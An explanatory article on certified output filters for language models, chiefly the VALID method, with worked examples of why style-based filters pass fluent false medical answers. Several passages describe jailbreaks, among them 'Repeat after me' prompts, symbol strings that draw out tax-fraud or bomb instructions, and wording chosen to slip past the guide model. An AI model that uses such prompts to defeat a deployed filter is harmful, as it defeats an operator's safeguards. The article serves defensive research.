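# Why style-based filters accept false answers from language models, and what can tell truth from style

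## Background: answers that sound right and are wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The same model can discuss medicine, tax law and football, but an organisation often wants it to discuss only one of these. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a public health service's chatbot that is meant to answer simple health questions, and a user who asks it for help with tax fraud. One safeguard is a filter, a second program that scores each answer and then releases or blocks it.

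Some filters compare an answer with text typical of the permitted subject. This works well against off-topic answers, such as tax advice, but much less well against false answers that stay on topic and are worded like a textbook. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call such answers "syntactically consistent but factually incorrect" in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*.

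Suppose that the model behind the health chatbot might write any of these four answers, the third because a user has steered it off the subject:

- A: "Low-dose aspirin reduces the risk of a second heart attack."
- B: "Low-dose aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack."
- C: "Online tax returns are due by 31 January."
- D: "lil dose of asprin makes a 2nd hart attack way less likly"

A is standard medical knowledge. B differs from A by one word, but a patient who believed it might stop taking a drug that protects them. C is true in Britain but irrelevant to a health chatbot. D gives the patient the same information as A but is spelled like a hurried text message.

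Now imagine two filters. One releases whatever reads like a medical textbook, and the other releases whatever is true.

| Answer | Reads like a medical textbook | True | Filter keyed to style | Filter keyed to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | releases | releases |
| B | yes | no | releases | refuses |
| C | no | yes | refuses | releases |
| D | no | yes | refuses | releases |

The two filters agree only about A. The style filter groups A with B, and the truth filter groups A with D. An operator may dislike D's spelling, but a patient who acts on D comes to no harm, so the sensible policy is to release A and D and stop B and C. Neither filter does that, and the truth filter releases the tax advice because it does not check an answer's subject.

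### How a text looks and what it asserts

Vocabulary, sentence patterns, length, tone and formatting are the surface features of a text. What the text asserts is the state of affairs that has to hold for it to be true. The step from A to B keeps almost every surface feature and reverses the assertion, while the step from A to D does the opposite. (The "almost" matters. An assertion can't change without some change in the wording, so the difference between A and B is there on the page for any filter to use. The trouble is how little of the surface it occupies.)

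Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, rewrote patients' messages to make the patients sound more hesitant or more excitable, without changing the clinical content. They then asked four language models and 36 medical students whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or other resources. The rewording changed the models' recommendations more than the students'.

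In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested the change from A to B. They trained an open model, OLMo-2, on statements linking pairs such as Paris and France, with a different grammatical pattern for each kind of relation. Then they replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms, as in "Where is Paris undefined?". The largest version still gave the trained answer to just over nine in ten prompts with either kind of swap. This result is striking, but the training set was built to tie grammar to subject. On a sentiment task, an off-the-shelf OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with synonyms and 0.46 with antonyms, so meaning did affect its answers there.

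The nearest thing to a contest between A, B and D is older. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions, some correct, some with planted factual errors, and some correct but written as a learner of English might write them. Judges then chose between pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. These are the ratings for answers of about 100 words:

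| Kind of answer | GPT-4 as judge | Expert judges | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1162 | 1091 |
| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1137 | 1074 |
| Correct, with spelling errors | 1213 | 1138 | 1041 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 771 | 1108 | 1015 |
| About three major factual errors | 861 | 892 | 1025 |

GPT-4's Elo ratings imply that it would prefer the fluent answer with one error to the correct, misspelt one about 76% of the time. Its instructions asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and did not mention spelling or grammar. However, the "minor" errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. B reverses medical advice, which puts it closer to the "major" class, and GPT-4 rated answers with several major errors well below misspelt ones (though above ungrammatical ones). The experts ranked the answers with several major errors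 last by a wide margin, while the crowd workers barely distinguished between any of the types of answer. This suggests that careful judges notice plain falsehoods but mostly miss small ones in good prose.

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested language models on false advice planted in real hospital discharge notes and on health myths collected from Reddit. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted the falsehood in almost 47% of cases when it came in a hospital note and in 9% when it came from Reddit. Eyal Klang, who co-led the work, concluded in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects whether these models accept it more than its correctness does. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods.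 A well-known myth may be easier to catch because many people have already debunked it.

*MedFact* (2025), a test built from Chinese medical texts, also found models better at spotting errors in fabricated misinformation than in encyclopedia prose. The gap shrank when the models had to locate the error, which is harder to do from tone alone. Formal prose is not always the most persuasive. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) compared six styles of misinformation and found that encyclopedic and scientific styles misled models more on questions that needed a single fact, while news reports and confident language misled them more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

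### How a language model scores a text

Wu and Aji instructed GPT-4 to compare answers and state a preference. The style filters discussed here instead compute a number from a language model's probabilities.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If hyphens and full stops count separately, answer A has 13 tokens.

At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), uses the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" as an example. The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". A model might give "blue" a probability of 0.3 and "refrigerator" a probability of 0.000001.

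The likelihood of a whole text is the product of these probabilities. In the notation of Emde and colleagues, a model $L$ that receives a question $x$ gives an answer $y$ of $N_y$ tokens the likelihood

$$L(y|x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N_y} l(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x),$$

where $l$ is the probability of the next token given the question and the tokens so far. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a likelihood of 0.01. Likelihoods shrink quickly with length: at 0.1 per token, the 13 tokens of answer A come to $10^{-13}$. A tiny likelihood is therefore no sign, by itself, that a text is odd.

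Such numbers are awkward, so people usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of the three-token text, in base 10, is −0.3 − 0.7 − 1 = −2. A value closer to zero means the text is more probable.

Perplexity removes the effect of length. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For the three-token text, the average is 2/3 in base 10, so the perplexity is $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Emde and colleagues give a made-up example in which a model trained on the permitted subject assigns a probability of 0.05 per token to an on-topic text and 0.01 per token to an off-topic one. Those texts have perplexities of 20 and 100, whatever their length.

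Each of these quantities describes how a text relates to a model, not anything about aspirin or hearts. Each is favourable when the text continues the way the model's training text usually did. They can reflect truth only indirectly, to the extent that the training text made true sentences more predictable than false ones.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Suppose a model trained on medical textbooks gives A a perplexity of 10, B 12, D 60 and C 90 (invented figures), and the filter rejects everything above 50. It accepts A and B and rejects D and C. B is a false acceptance, and D is a false rejection. With two good answers and two bad ones, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 50%.

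Real filters do far better than that on ordinary test data. In several experiments, Emde and colleagues set the threshold to give a false rejection rate of 10%, meaning that the filter refused one in ten genuine answers on the permitted subject. Terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues treat an off-topic answer as the "positive" case, as a medical test treats a disease, so their false positive rate is the share of good medical answers that the filter refuses.

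Changing the threshold can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. Raising it to 70 releases D but still releases B, and lowering it to 11 stops B but still refuses D. Any threshold that releases both A and D also releases B, because B's score lies between theirs.

The usual measure of a detector's ranking is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad answer as worse than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has four pairs of one bad and one good answer. The detector correctly ranks C as worse than both A and D, and B as worse than A, but it wrongly ranks B as better than D. It gets three of the four pairs right, so its AUC is 0.75.

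That average combines very different results. With C as the only bad answer the AUC is 1, and with B as the only bad answer it is 0.5, even though the filter and the good answers are the same in both cases. An AUC therefore means little unless we know which bad answers were in the test. A near-perfect AUC against tax advice doesn't show how well the filter would do against false medical answers.

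### What "syntactically consistent" covers

Zhang and colleagues use their phrase when discussing guide models, which are small language models trained on text from the permitted subject. VALID, the filter that Emde and colleagues introduced, relies on a guide model's probabilities to decide which answers to release. Zhang and colleagues argue that a guide trained from scratch on limited text may fail to separate texts that share surface features, "such as writing style or domain-specific terminology". They expect this weakness to show most clearly with answers that fit the subject's usual form but are factually wrong, such as B.

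Zhang and colleagues use "syntactically" to refer to form in general, which covers word choice, phrasing and tone as well as grammar. Shaib and colleagues use it more narrowly, for sequences of parts of speech. In the narrow sense, "Online filing reduces the risk of a late tax return" would be syntactically consistent with medical text, because it has the same sequence of parts of speech as answer A (adjective, noun, verb and so on). Zhang and colleagues plainly don't mean this, since "filing" and "tax" don't belong to medical vocabulary. Their own list of shared features includes terminology, and when they build a test set of such answers, they describe the falsehoods as "stylistically plausible".

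Emde and colleagues had already conceded much the same weakness. They wrote that their guide might in most instances be unable to tell apart "semantically opposite but similar sentences", such as A and B.

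## Domain certificates and the guide model

Despite this weakness, VALID offers a certificate, which is a limit on a model's behaviour that someone has proved for every possible prompt, including those nobody has tried yet. Most safeguards for language models are backed only by a record of the attacks they have withstood, and users keep finding new prompts that get round them ("jailbreaks"). In Emde and colleagues' example, the health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud, but gives a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd symbols to the same request.

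### The target domain and the forbidden set

A proof needs an exact definition of the answers the system must not produce. Emde and colleagues divide all possible token sequences into the target domain, which contains the texts the deployed system should produce, such as answers to medical questions, and the rest, which are out of domain. They choose a forbidden set, $\mathbb{F}$, from the out-of-domain sequences, and the certificate covers only the sequences in $\mathbb{F}$.

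They leave some off-topic text out of $\mathbb{F}$ because it isn't worth guarding against. Their example is "The sky is blue." repeated three times, which doesn't answer a medical question but is harmless and useless to an attacker. They suggest that operators ask whether an attacker would want the text, and whether it could harm users, the operator or third parties. A recipe for tax fraud meets both criteria, so it belongs in the forbidden set. A love poem is harmless, but people might well use a free health chatbot to write poetry at the operator's expense, so an operator may want to forbid that too.

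The filter's calculation uses only the probabilities of two models, not these judgements. The operator needs a low limit for the answers in the forbidden set.

### A limit on each answer

The basic guarantee concerns a single answer $y$. A model $L$ has an atomic certificate $\epsilon_y$ for that answer if

$$L(y|x) \le \epsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The certificate must hold for every prompt. An ordinary language model has no useful certificate, because a user can type "Repeat after me:" followed by $y$, and the probability of $y$ may then be close to 1. A good filter would have a high $\epsilon_y$ for answers in the target domain, so that they can pass, and a tiny one for forbidden answers.

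The domain certificate applies one limit to the whole list. A model has a domain certificate $\epsilon$ if

$$L(y|x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \text{ in } \mathbb{F}.$$

The worst forbidden answer therefore sets the value of $\epsilon$. This value limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, not the chance of getting *some* forbidden answer, which is what an operator would want to know. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the forbidden answers, and there are a great many ways to word tax advice. If there are $10^{12}$ of them and each has a limit of $10^{-10}$, the limits add up to 100. No probability exceeds 1 anyway, so the certificate puts no limit on how often the chatbot gives tax advice.

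Emde and colleagues define the sum but do not try to compute it, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe $\mathbb{F}$ precisely. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the size in two of their experiments, there are about $10^{54}$ sequences of ten tokens. For the same reason, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives only upper and lower estimates of the total probability of harmful output. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a response to a single prompt has a given property, however the response is worded. A domain certificate instead covers all prompts at once, but only one wording at a time.

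The forbidden set $\mathbb{F}$ is also too large to check in full, so Emde and colleagues report the worst limit found in a finite sample of off-topic answers. This limit is proved for the sampled answers but is only an estimate for the rest of $\mathbb{F}$. The estimate is probably optimistic, since the worst case in a sample can't be worse than the worst case in the full set.

They give the example of an operator who handles ten requests a second and could tolerate one forbidden answer from the sample per year, and they recommend an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests a second come to about 315 million a year, so any one particular answer could appear at most about 0.3 times a year, which is within the operator's limit. But the limit covers the whole sample, and if the sample held a thousand answers, the same certificate would allow up to about 300 appearances a year.

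### The ideal generator and its stand-in

To get such limits, Emde and colleagues first imagine an ideal generator, $\Omega$, that gives high probability to texts in the target domain and zero probability to everything in $\mathbb{F}$. If the probability $L$ gives each answer were at most, say, a thousand times the probability $\Omega$ gives it, $L$ could never produce a forbidden answer, because a thousand times zero is zero.

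Nobody has an ideal generator, so the guide model $G$ takes its place. $G$ assigns small but nonzero probabilities to off-topic text, so the limits are also small but nonzero. Their quality depends on how closely $G$ resembles $\Omega$.

The guide model scores the answer without the question as input. This loses information, since "Once a year" could be good advice about filing tax returns and bad advice about showering. But it also makes $G(y)$ a fixed number that no prompt can change, and the proof depends on that.

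The idea comes from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) want a generator that stays close to a "safe" model, meaning one that never had access to the copyrighted work. They split the training data in two and train a model on each half. A work that occurs only once in the data is missing from one half, so the model trained on that half is safe for that work. Their algorithm CP-k draws outputs from the main model until it finds one whose probability under the main model is at most $2^k$ times its probability under each half-model.

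VALID uses the same accept-or-redraw test, but its reference model, the guide, never sees the prompt. In the copyright setting the safe model does see the prompt, so a user who pastes in a poem and asks the system to print it will get the poem. Vyas and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. In a topic filter, it would let users get off-topic text by pasting it into the prompt, and hiding the prompt from the guide prevents this.

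The two algorithms also differ in when they stop. CP-k keeps drawing until it accepts something, and its guarantee is weaker on prompts for which it accepts few outputs. VALID stops after a fixed number of attempts, so its guarantee is the same for all prompts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a more recent method from the copyright research, does not redraw. It restricts the model's next-token probabilities at each step so that the total departure from a safe model stays within a budget. That budget limits the average departure over the texts the model writes, whereas VALID's limit holds for each text separately.

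### How VALID works

VALID stands for "Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal". The operator chooses a threshold $k$ and a maximum number of attempts $T$. For each prompt $x$:

1. The language model $L$ writes a candidate answer $y$, with $N$ tokens.
2. The filter computes the log-likelihood ratio, $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}$.
3. If the ratio is at most $kN$, the system releases $y$ and stops.
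4. If not, it discards $y$ and goes back to step 1. After $T$ failures it returns the word "Abstained".

With base-2 logarithms, the ratio is in bits, and each bit is a factor of two. A ratio of 10 bits means that $L$ gave the answer about a thousand times the probability that $G$ did. Off-topic answers tend to have high ratios because $L$ can write fluently about tax, while $G$ was never trained on the subject.

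The threshold grows with $N$ because the ratio does. Suppose $G$ gives each token the probability from the earlier example, 0.05 for medical answers and 0.01 for tax advice, and $L$ gives every token 0.1. The ratio grows by 1 bit per token for medical answers and by about 3.3 bits per token for tax advice. A fixed threshold of 20 bits would reject a 30-token medical answer (30 bits) and accept 5 tokens of tax advice (17 bits). A threshold of 2 bits per token would accept the medical answer and reject the tax advice.

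Retrying helps when good answers happen to fail the test. If half of $L$'s candidates for a prompt would fail, the system abstains half the time with one attempt but only 3% of the time with five, and it needs about two candidates on average. In their medical experiment, Emde and colleagues found that five attempts roughly halved the false rejection rate for values of $k$ above 2. Retrying only helps if $L$ varies its answers. At a sampling temperature near zero, $L$ writes almost the same answer every time, so the filter would reject it all five times.

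### The proof

Call the whole system $M$, so that $M(y|x)$ is the probability that a user who types $x$ receives $y$. The theorem is that for every prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

Fix a prompt and an answer. The test in step 3 involves no chance: for this pair, it either always rejects or always accepts.

If it rejects, the user never receives $y$, so $M(y|x) = 0$ and the limit holds trivially.

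If it accepts, then $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, which rearranges to $L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. The user receives $y$ if the system gets as far as some attempt $t$ and $L$ then writes $y$. The chance of getting as far as attempt $t$ is at most 1, and there are $T$ attempts, so

$$M(y|x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{attempt } t \text{ takes place}) \cdot L(y|x) \le T \cdot L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

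The prompt $x$ appears only on the left side of the inequality, so no prompt can push $M(y|x)$ over the limit. The limit holds regardless of how good $G$ is or what it has learned, though a bad guide gives useless limits.

A clever prompt can't get round the filter, because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer to pass has to make $L$ less likely to produce it. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the answer "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. $L$ is very likely to write this sentence when told to repeat it, fairly likely when asked what a cow drinks, and less likely when asked which animal drinks milk. $G(y)$ is the same in all three cases. So if the filter rejects the sentence as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", it must also reject it after the order to repeat, where the ratio is higher. It might accept the sentence after the question about animals, but only because $L$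 was unlikely to write it there.

The attacker can still go after a different answer. Emde and colleagues consider a prompt that tells $L$ to begin with a string of symbols such as "!!!-+!" and then explain how to build a bomb, where the symbols happen to raise $G$'s probability for the text. This doesn't violate the theorem, since the answer with the symbols is a different $y$ with its own, higher limit. They think such an attack would be hard, because the attacker sees only whether an answer got through, not $G$'s scores, and because $G$ wasn't trained on any text about bombs. That seems plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. The attack also shows a limit of testing on a finite sample of ordinary off-topic text, which isn't chosen to score well under $G$ the way an attacker's text would be.

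### An example with ten tokens

To keep the numbers round, we assume that answers A (aspirin reduces the risk of a second heart attack) and C (online tax returns are due by 31 January) each have ten tokens. We set $k = 2$ and $T = 1$ and use the per-token probabilities above.

| | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| $L$'s probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $G$'s probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
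| $L(y \mid x)$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| $G(y)$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 10 bits | 33 bits |
| Threshold $kN$ | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Decision | accept | reject |
| Certified limit $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ |

$L$ assigns both answers the same probability, so the difference comes entirely from the guide. The limit for C holds even if a user tells $L$ to recite the sentence. $L$ might then assign the sentence a probability of 0.9, the ratio would be 66 bits, and the filter would reject the answer.

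The limit for A is a thousand times higher than $L$'s probability of writing it here, so the filter accepts A. But if a patient asks a question to which A is the obvious reply, $L$ might give each token a probability of 0.5. That is ten times the probability $G$ gives, or a difference of 3.3 bits per token, and the filter would refuse a correct answer because $L$'s probability for it was too high. Operators therefore need a $k$ high enough to accept confident answers on the subject, but every increase in $k$ also loosens the limits on all other text.

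At $k = 2$, longer answers also have tighter limits, because each further token multiplies A's limit by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and C's by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The effect weakens as $k$ grows. At $k = 5.35$, a value that worked well in the medical experiment, each further token multiplies C's limit by about 0.41, and ten tokens bring it down to about $10^{-4}$.

With the same numbers, a strong domain certificate could coexist with a useless filter. Suppose a prompt makes $L$ give tax advice in very varied wording, choosing at each of the ten positions among 25 equally likely tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under $G$. Every token then has a probability of 0.04 under $L$, exactly 2 bits above $G$, so the filter accepts every answer and the user always gets tax advice. There are about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ possible wordings, each with a probability of $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$, which is just within the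 certificate's limit. Real models don't spread their choices so evenly, but the theorem doesn't rule out this extreme case.

One could limit the probability of the whole set of forbidden answers by adding up the limits on each answer, as Vyas and colleagues do in copyright for every output that resembles the protected work. For VALID, this gives a total probability for forbidden answers of length $N$ of at most $2^{kN} \cdot T$ times the probability that $G$ itself writes one. At $k = 2$ and ten tokens, this limit is informative only if $G$ writes a forbidden answer less than once in a million tries, which one could perhaps check by sampling. At 50 tokens, the rate would have to be below once in $10^{30}$, which is too rare to check by sampling.

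### The experiments

Emde and colleagues built three systems. Parameters, in the table, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size.

| Target domain | Language model $L$ | Guide $G$ | Guide's training text | Off-topic test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 33.7 million parameters | TinyShakespeare, a collection of his plays | Film reviews, a language-understanding test, an old Bible text |
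| Computer-science news | Gemma-2, 2 billion | 109.3 million | Computing posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection | Other newsgroups, and the texts in the row above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3, 8 billion | 184 million | PubMedQA, about 200,000 questions and answers on medical research | SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions and answers |

All three guides started from random weights and learned only from text in the target domain. For medicine, Emde and colleagues then trained the guide further on $L$'s answers to PubMedQA questions, without the questions, to adapt it to $L$'s writing style. Training took about two hours in total on eight high-end processors.

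The researchers tried to keep the task from being too easy. The newsgroup posts were full of stray symbols and odd spacing, which a model could use to recognise them without regard to content. They had another language model clean up the posts. In the plays, they changed the speakers' names from capitals to ordinary type. They also added the Bible to the off-topic texts because its language is close to Shakespeare's. These steps removed differences in formatting, but most of the off-topic text still differed from the target domain in vocabulary and phrasing.

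#### Limits on single answers

With $k$ set so that the filter refused 10% of genuine answers, 95% of the off-topic samples in each of the three systems had a certified limit below $10^{-10}$. Off-topic answers generally had much tighter limits than in-domain answers, as they should. The gap was smallest for medicine, which Emde and colleagues traced to answer length. The SQuAD answers were shorter than the medical ones, and short answers have higher probabilities under any model. When they resampled the two sets to match in length, the gap widened.

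The ten-token answers above had a probability of $10^{-10}$ under $L$ without any filter, so a limit of $10^{-10}$ does not by itself show that the filter helps. To measure what the filter adds, Emde and colleagues define the constriction ratio, which is the limit for $L$ alone divided by the limit for $M$. Since $L$ alone has no useful proved limit, they substitute its probability of giving the answer to an ordinary prompt. This understates the filter's benefit, because a hostile prompt could make $L$ much more likely to give the answer. In the ten-token example, the constriction ratio is about $10^4$ for C and about $10^{-3}$ for A.

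For medicine, the median constriction ratio of off-topic answers was about $10^{24}$, and 99% of them had a ratio above $10^6$. The medians for Shakespeare and computer-science news were higher. Length explains at least some of the difference, because the ratio is a product over tokens and the test passages in those two systems were 128 tokens long, far longer than most of the SQuAD answers.

These huge numbers are less independent of the detection results than they look. With one attempt, the logarithm of the constriction ratio is the log-likelihood ratio minus the threshold. For C, that is 33 − 20 = 13 bits, or a factor of about $10^4$. The constriction ratio is therefore above 1 exactly when the filter rejects the answer, and its size shows how far the answer missed the threshold. Any answer that passes has a ratio of 1 or less, whatever is wrong with it.

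The medical filter detected off-topic answers best at $k = 5.35$, where it rejected 99% of them and only 1% of the genuine answers. The median constriction ratio at that setting was $10^{19}$. Lowering $k$ further tightens the limits but rejects more genuine answers, so the best setting for detection differs from the best setting for certification.

#### Answers that the model wrote itself

Those results are for answers taken from datasets. In use, the filter is applied to what $L$ writes, so Emde and colleagues also gave $L$ the medical and off-topic questions and tested its replies. At the best threshold for detection, the median constriction ratio rose to $10^{40}$.

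The certificates are much weaker for some off-topic replies than for the median one. In a comparison of guides of different sizes, with 10% false rejection, the ratio of $L$'s ordinary probability to the certified limit had a median of $10^{33}$ for the 184-million-parameter guide, but a tenth percentile of $10^{-8}$. For at least one off-topic reply in ten, the limit was therefore at least a hundred million times higher than $L$'s ordinary probability, and the filter would have let the reply through. At 20% false rejection the tenth percentile rose to $10^3$. A guide with 60 million parameters did about as well as the largest one, and one with 27 million did worse. Emde and colleagues suspect that beyond some size the guide starts to memorise its limited training text.

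Although the guide is trained on the right subject, it is too unreliable to answer the questions itself. Emde and colleagues tested this on an artificial task of sorting and altering strings of characters. A small model trained only on the target task produced valid sequences 60 to 67% of the time, against 91 to 93% for the general model. In VALID, the guide only has to recognise text from the domain, which is easier than writing it well.

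#### Limits on the whole sample

The domain certificate is stricter because it depends on the worst answer in the sample. For medicine, Emde and colleagues reached $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ with one attempt and a false rejection rate of 15%. They call this remarkable, and it is for a guarantee that covers all possible prompts. But it is ten thousand times weaker than the $10^{-9}$ they recommend for an operator who receives ten requests a second. At that traffic, $10^{-5}$ would allow the worst answer in the sample to appear up to nine times a day if every request were a perfectly designed attack. Tighter certificates also lead to more refusals. Their benchmark PubMedQA@ε shows this because it counts a correct answer only if the certified filter lets it through.

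For computer-science news, the "worst" figure is the 99.99th percentile rather than the maximum. Both models gave their highest probabilities to test texts that just repeated a phrase such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", and Emde and colleagues reasoned that such texts are of no use to an attacker.

The choice of off-topic text can greatly change the result. Zhang and colleagues later tested VALID for medicine against replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models, after removing the medical ones. To get any $\epsilon$ below 1, the filter had to refuse more than half of the good medical answers. Both studies used the same theorem and protected the same subject, but the off-topic text was short factual answers in the earlier study and chatbot replies on whatever people asked about in the later one.

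The medical results of Emde and colleagues thus depend heavily on SQuAD. They removed its medical and biological topics, such as asthma, antibiotics and the Black Death, along with ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which might describe tourism or a disease. This was sensible for testing whether a filter keeps a chatbot on topic, since it left no doubt about which answers were off topic. But the 99% rejection rate applies only to general trivia like C, since the test contained no false medical answers like B.

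## Whether a false answer counts as outside the domain

Whether the tests should have included answers like B ("Low-dose aspirin raises the risk of a second heart attack") depends on what "domain" means. If the domain is a subject, in this case medicine, B is inside it, and a filter that releases B doesn't violate the certificate. If the domain is the set of answers an operator would be content to give, B is outside it and belongs in the forbidden set with the tax advice. The theorem holds on both readings because it gives a limit for every possible answer, but the readings differ on which limits need to be low.

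### The domain as a subject

Emde and colleagues define the target domain as a set of desired topics, and they count an attack as successful when a prompt draws out a coherent answer on some other topic. Since their guide often can't distinguish a sentence from its opposite, they write that VALID can probably "shush" a model but not align it. That is, it can stop a health chatbot from discussing tax but can't improve its medical advice.

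Staying on the subject has some value in itself. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) defines "operational safety" as a model's ability to accept or refuse queries appropriately when it has a specific purpose. The risk it describes is crossing a boundary that an organisation has set, whatever the answer contains. A health chatbot that writes love poems is unsafe in this sense, even though the poems are harmless.

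A subject is also easier to specify than truth. Anyone can see that C, the answer about tax returns, isn't medical. Someone has to know the evidence on aspirin to tell A from B, and that evidence changes. Doctors once recommended daily aspirin to many healthy older people and now mostly advise them not to start. Harm is hard to specify too. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) that "harmful behavior" has no natural definition in terms of the text. To prove anything about a filter for harmful prompts, they had to define harm as a region around the filter's internal representations of known harmful prompts.

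Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter for a model that can produce any text can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No algorithm can do that for truth in arithmetic, so a filter that stops every false statement of arithmetic must also stop infinitely many true ones. This limit matters less for a health chatbot because the proof needs outputs of unlimited length. Amer and colleagues note that exact filters can exist when length is bounded, as it is for any real chatbot. The proof also doesn't set a minimum on how often a filter errs in practice. The difficulty for a health service is that somebody has to say which answers are false.

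### The domain as the set of acceptable answers

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the other reading. In their definition, the forbidden set contains whatever the model must avoid, such as "harmful, unsafe, or inappropriate responses", and nothing requires those responses to be off topic. They say outright that misleading answers in the subject's usual style should be rejected. (They don't keep to this throughout. When they describe the negative examples for training their own guides, they ask only for responses unrelated to medicine.)

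The argument for this reading is that operators restrict a chatbot to prevent harm. B could endanger a patient, while a health service's chatbot hurts nobody by giving a tax deadline. B could also occur without an attacker, in response to an ordinary question about aspirin.

Emde and colleagues suggest choosing forbidden texts by asking whether an attacker would want a text and whether it could harm anyone. One "yes" can be enough to justify protection, and B gets two. Somebody who wanted to embarrass the health service could publish a screenshot of B, and damage to an operator's reputation is among the motives they list. B could also clearly harm patients. But Emde and colleagues include only texts outside the target domain in the forbidden set, so the operator sorts texts by subject first and never asks the two questions about B, because its subject is inside the domain.

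If operators did apply the questions to medical answers, they would get a list of dangerous answers, which would differ somewhat from a list of false ones. The list would omit a wrong date for the invention of aspirin, because it harms nobody, but might well include a true statement of a drug's fatal dose.

One of Emde and colleagues' own examples doesn't fit comfortably with reading "domain" as topic. To show why operators need restrictions, they cite a supermarket's meal-planning tool that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. Those suggestions were on topic, since a meal planner is meant to produce recipes. A guide trained on recipes might still have caught them by their vocabulary, because bleach rarely appears in cookbooks, but it would have had more trouble with a recipe that undercooks chicken. On their project page, Emde and colleagues also quote a question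 from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio about systems that are provably unlikely to take a *harmful* action, which goes well beyond staying on topic.

Other certificates are already defined by harm. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper limit on the probability that a model, in a given configuration, produces output that a guardrail model rates as unsafe. Nobody has to describe the forbidden outputs by hand, but a falsehood that the guardrail model rates as safe doesn't count towards the risk.

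With VALID, an operator could add B to the forbidden set, but would then have to accept a weaker certificate or have the filter refuse A. In the ten-token example, suppose the guide gives "raises" half the probability of "reduces" and otherwise treats A and B alike. The certified limit for B is then half the limit for A, whatever the threshold. If C is the only forbidden answer, a certificate of $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$ holds at $k = 2$, where C's limit is $10^{-14}$. If B is forbidden too, $k$ has to fall to about 0.44 bits per token to keep that certificate. A's log-likelihood ratio is 1 bit per token, which is above this threshold, so the filter would refuse A.

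A low limit for B wouldn't show that the filter stops it, either. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Emde and colleagues reported that about 60% of genuine medical answers had a certified limit of $10^{-10}$ or less, at a setting where the filter refused only 10% of them. So at least half of the genuine answers had a tiny limit and still passed. Long answers get tiny limits just because they are long. An operator who added long false answers to the forbidden set could therefore report tiny limits for them even if the filter blocked none of them.

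### "Once a year"

The "Once a year" example illustrates a deeper problem with the acceptable-answer reading. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" to both "How often is a tax report due?" and "How often should I shower?", and a filter that accepts the answer both times.

The two questions in that example are on different subjects, but the same thing can happen within medicine. "Once a day" is the right answer to a question about low-dose aspirin, but it could kill someone who asked about methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week. "Once a day" is neither true nor false until we know the question. The forbidden set contains answers without their questions, so an operator has to forbid "Once a day" for everyone or for no one. A guide with complete medical knowledge couldn't help, because it would receive the same three words in both cases.

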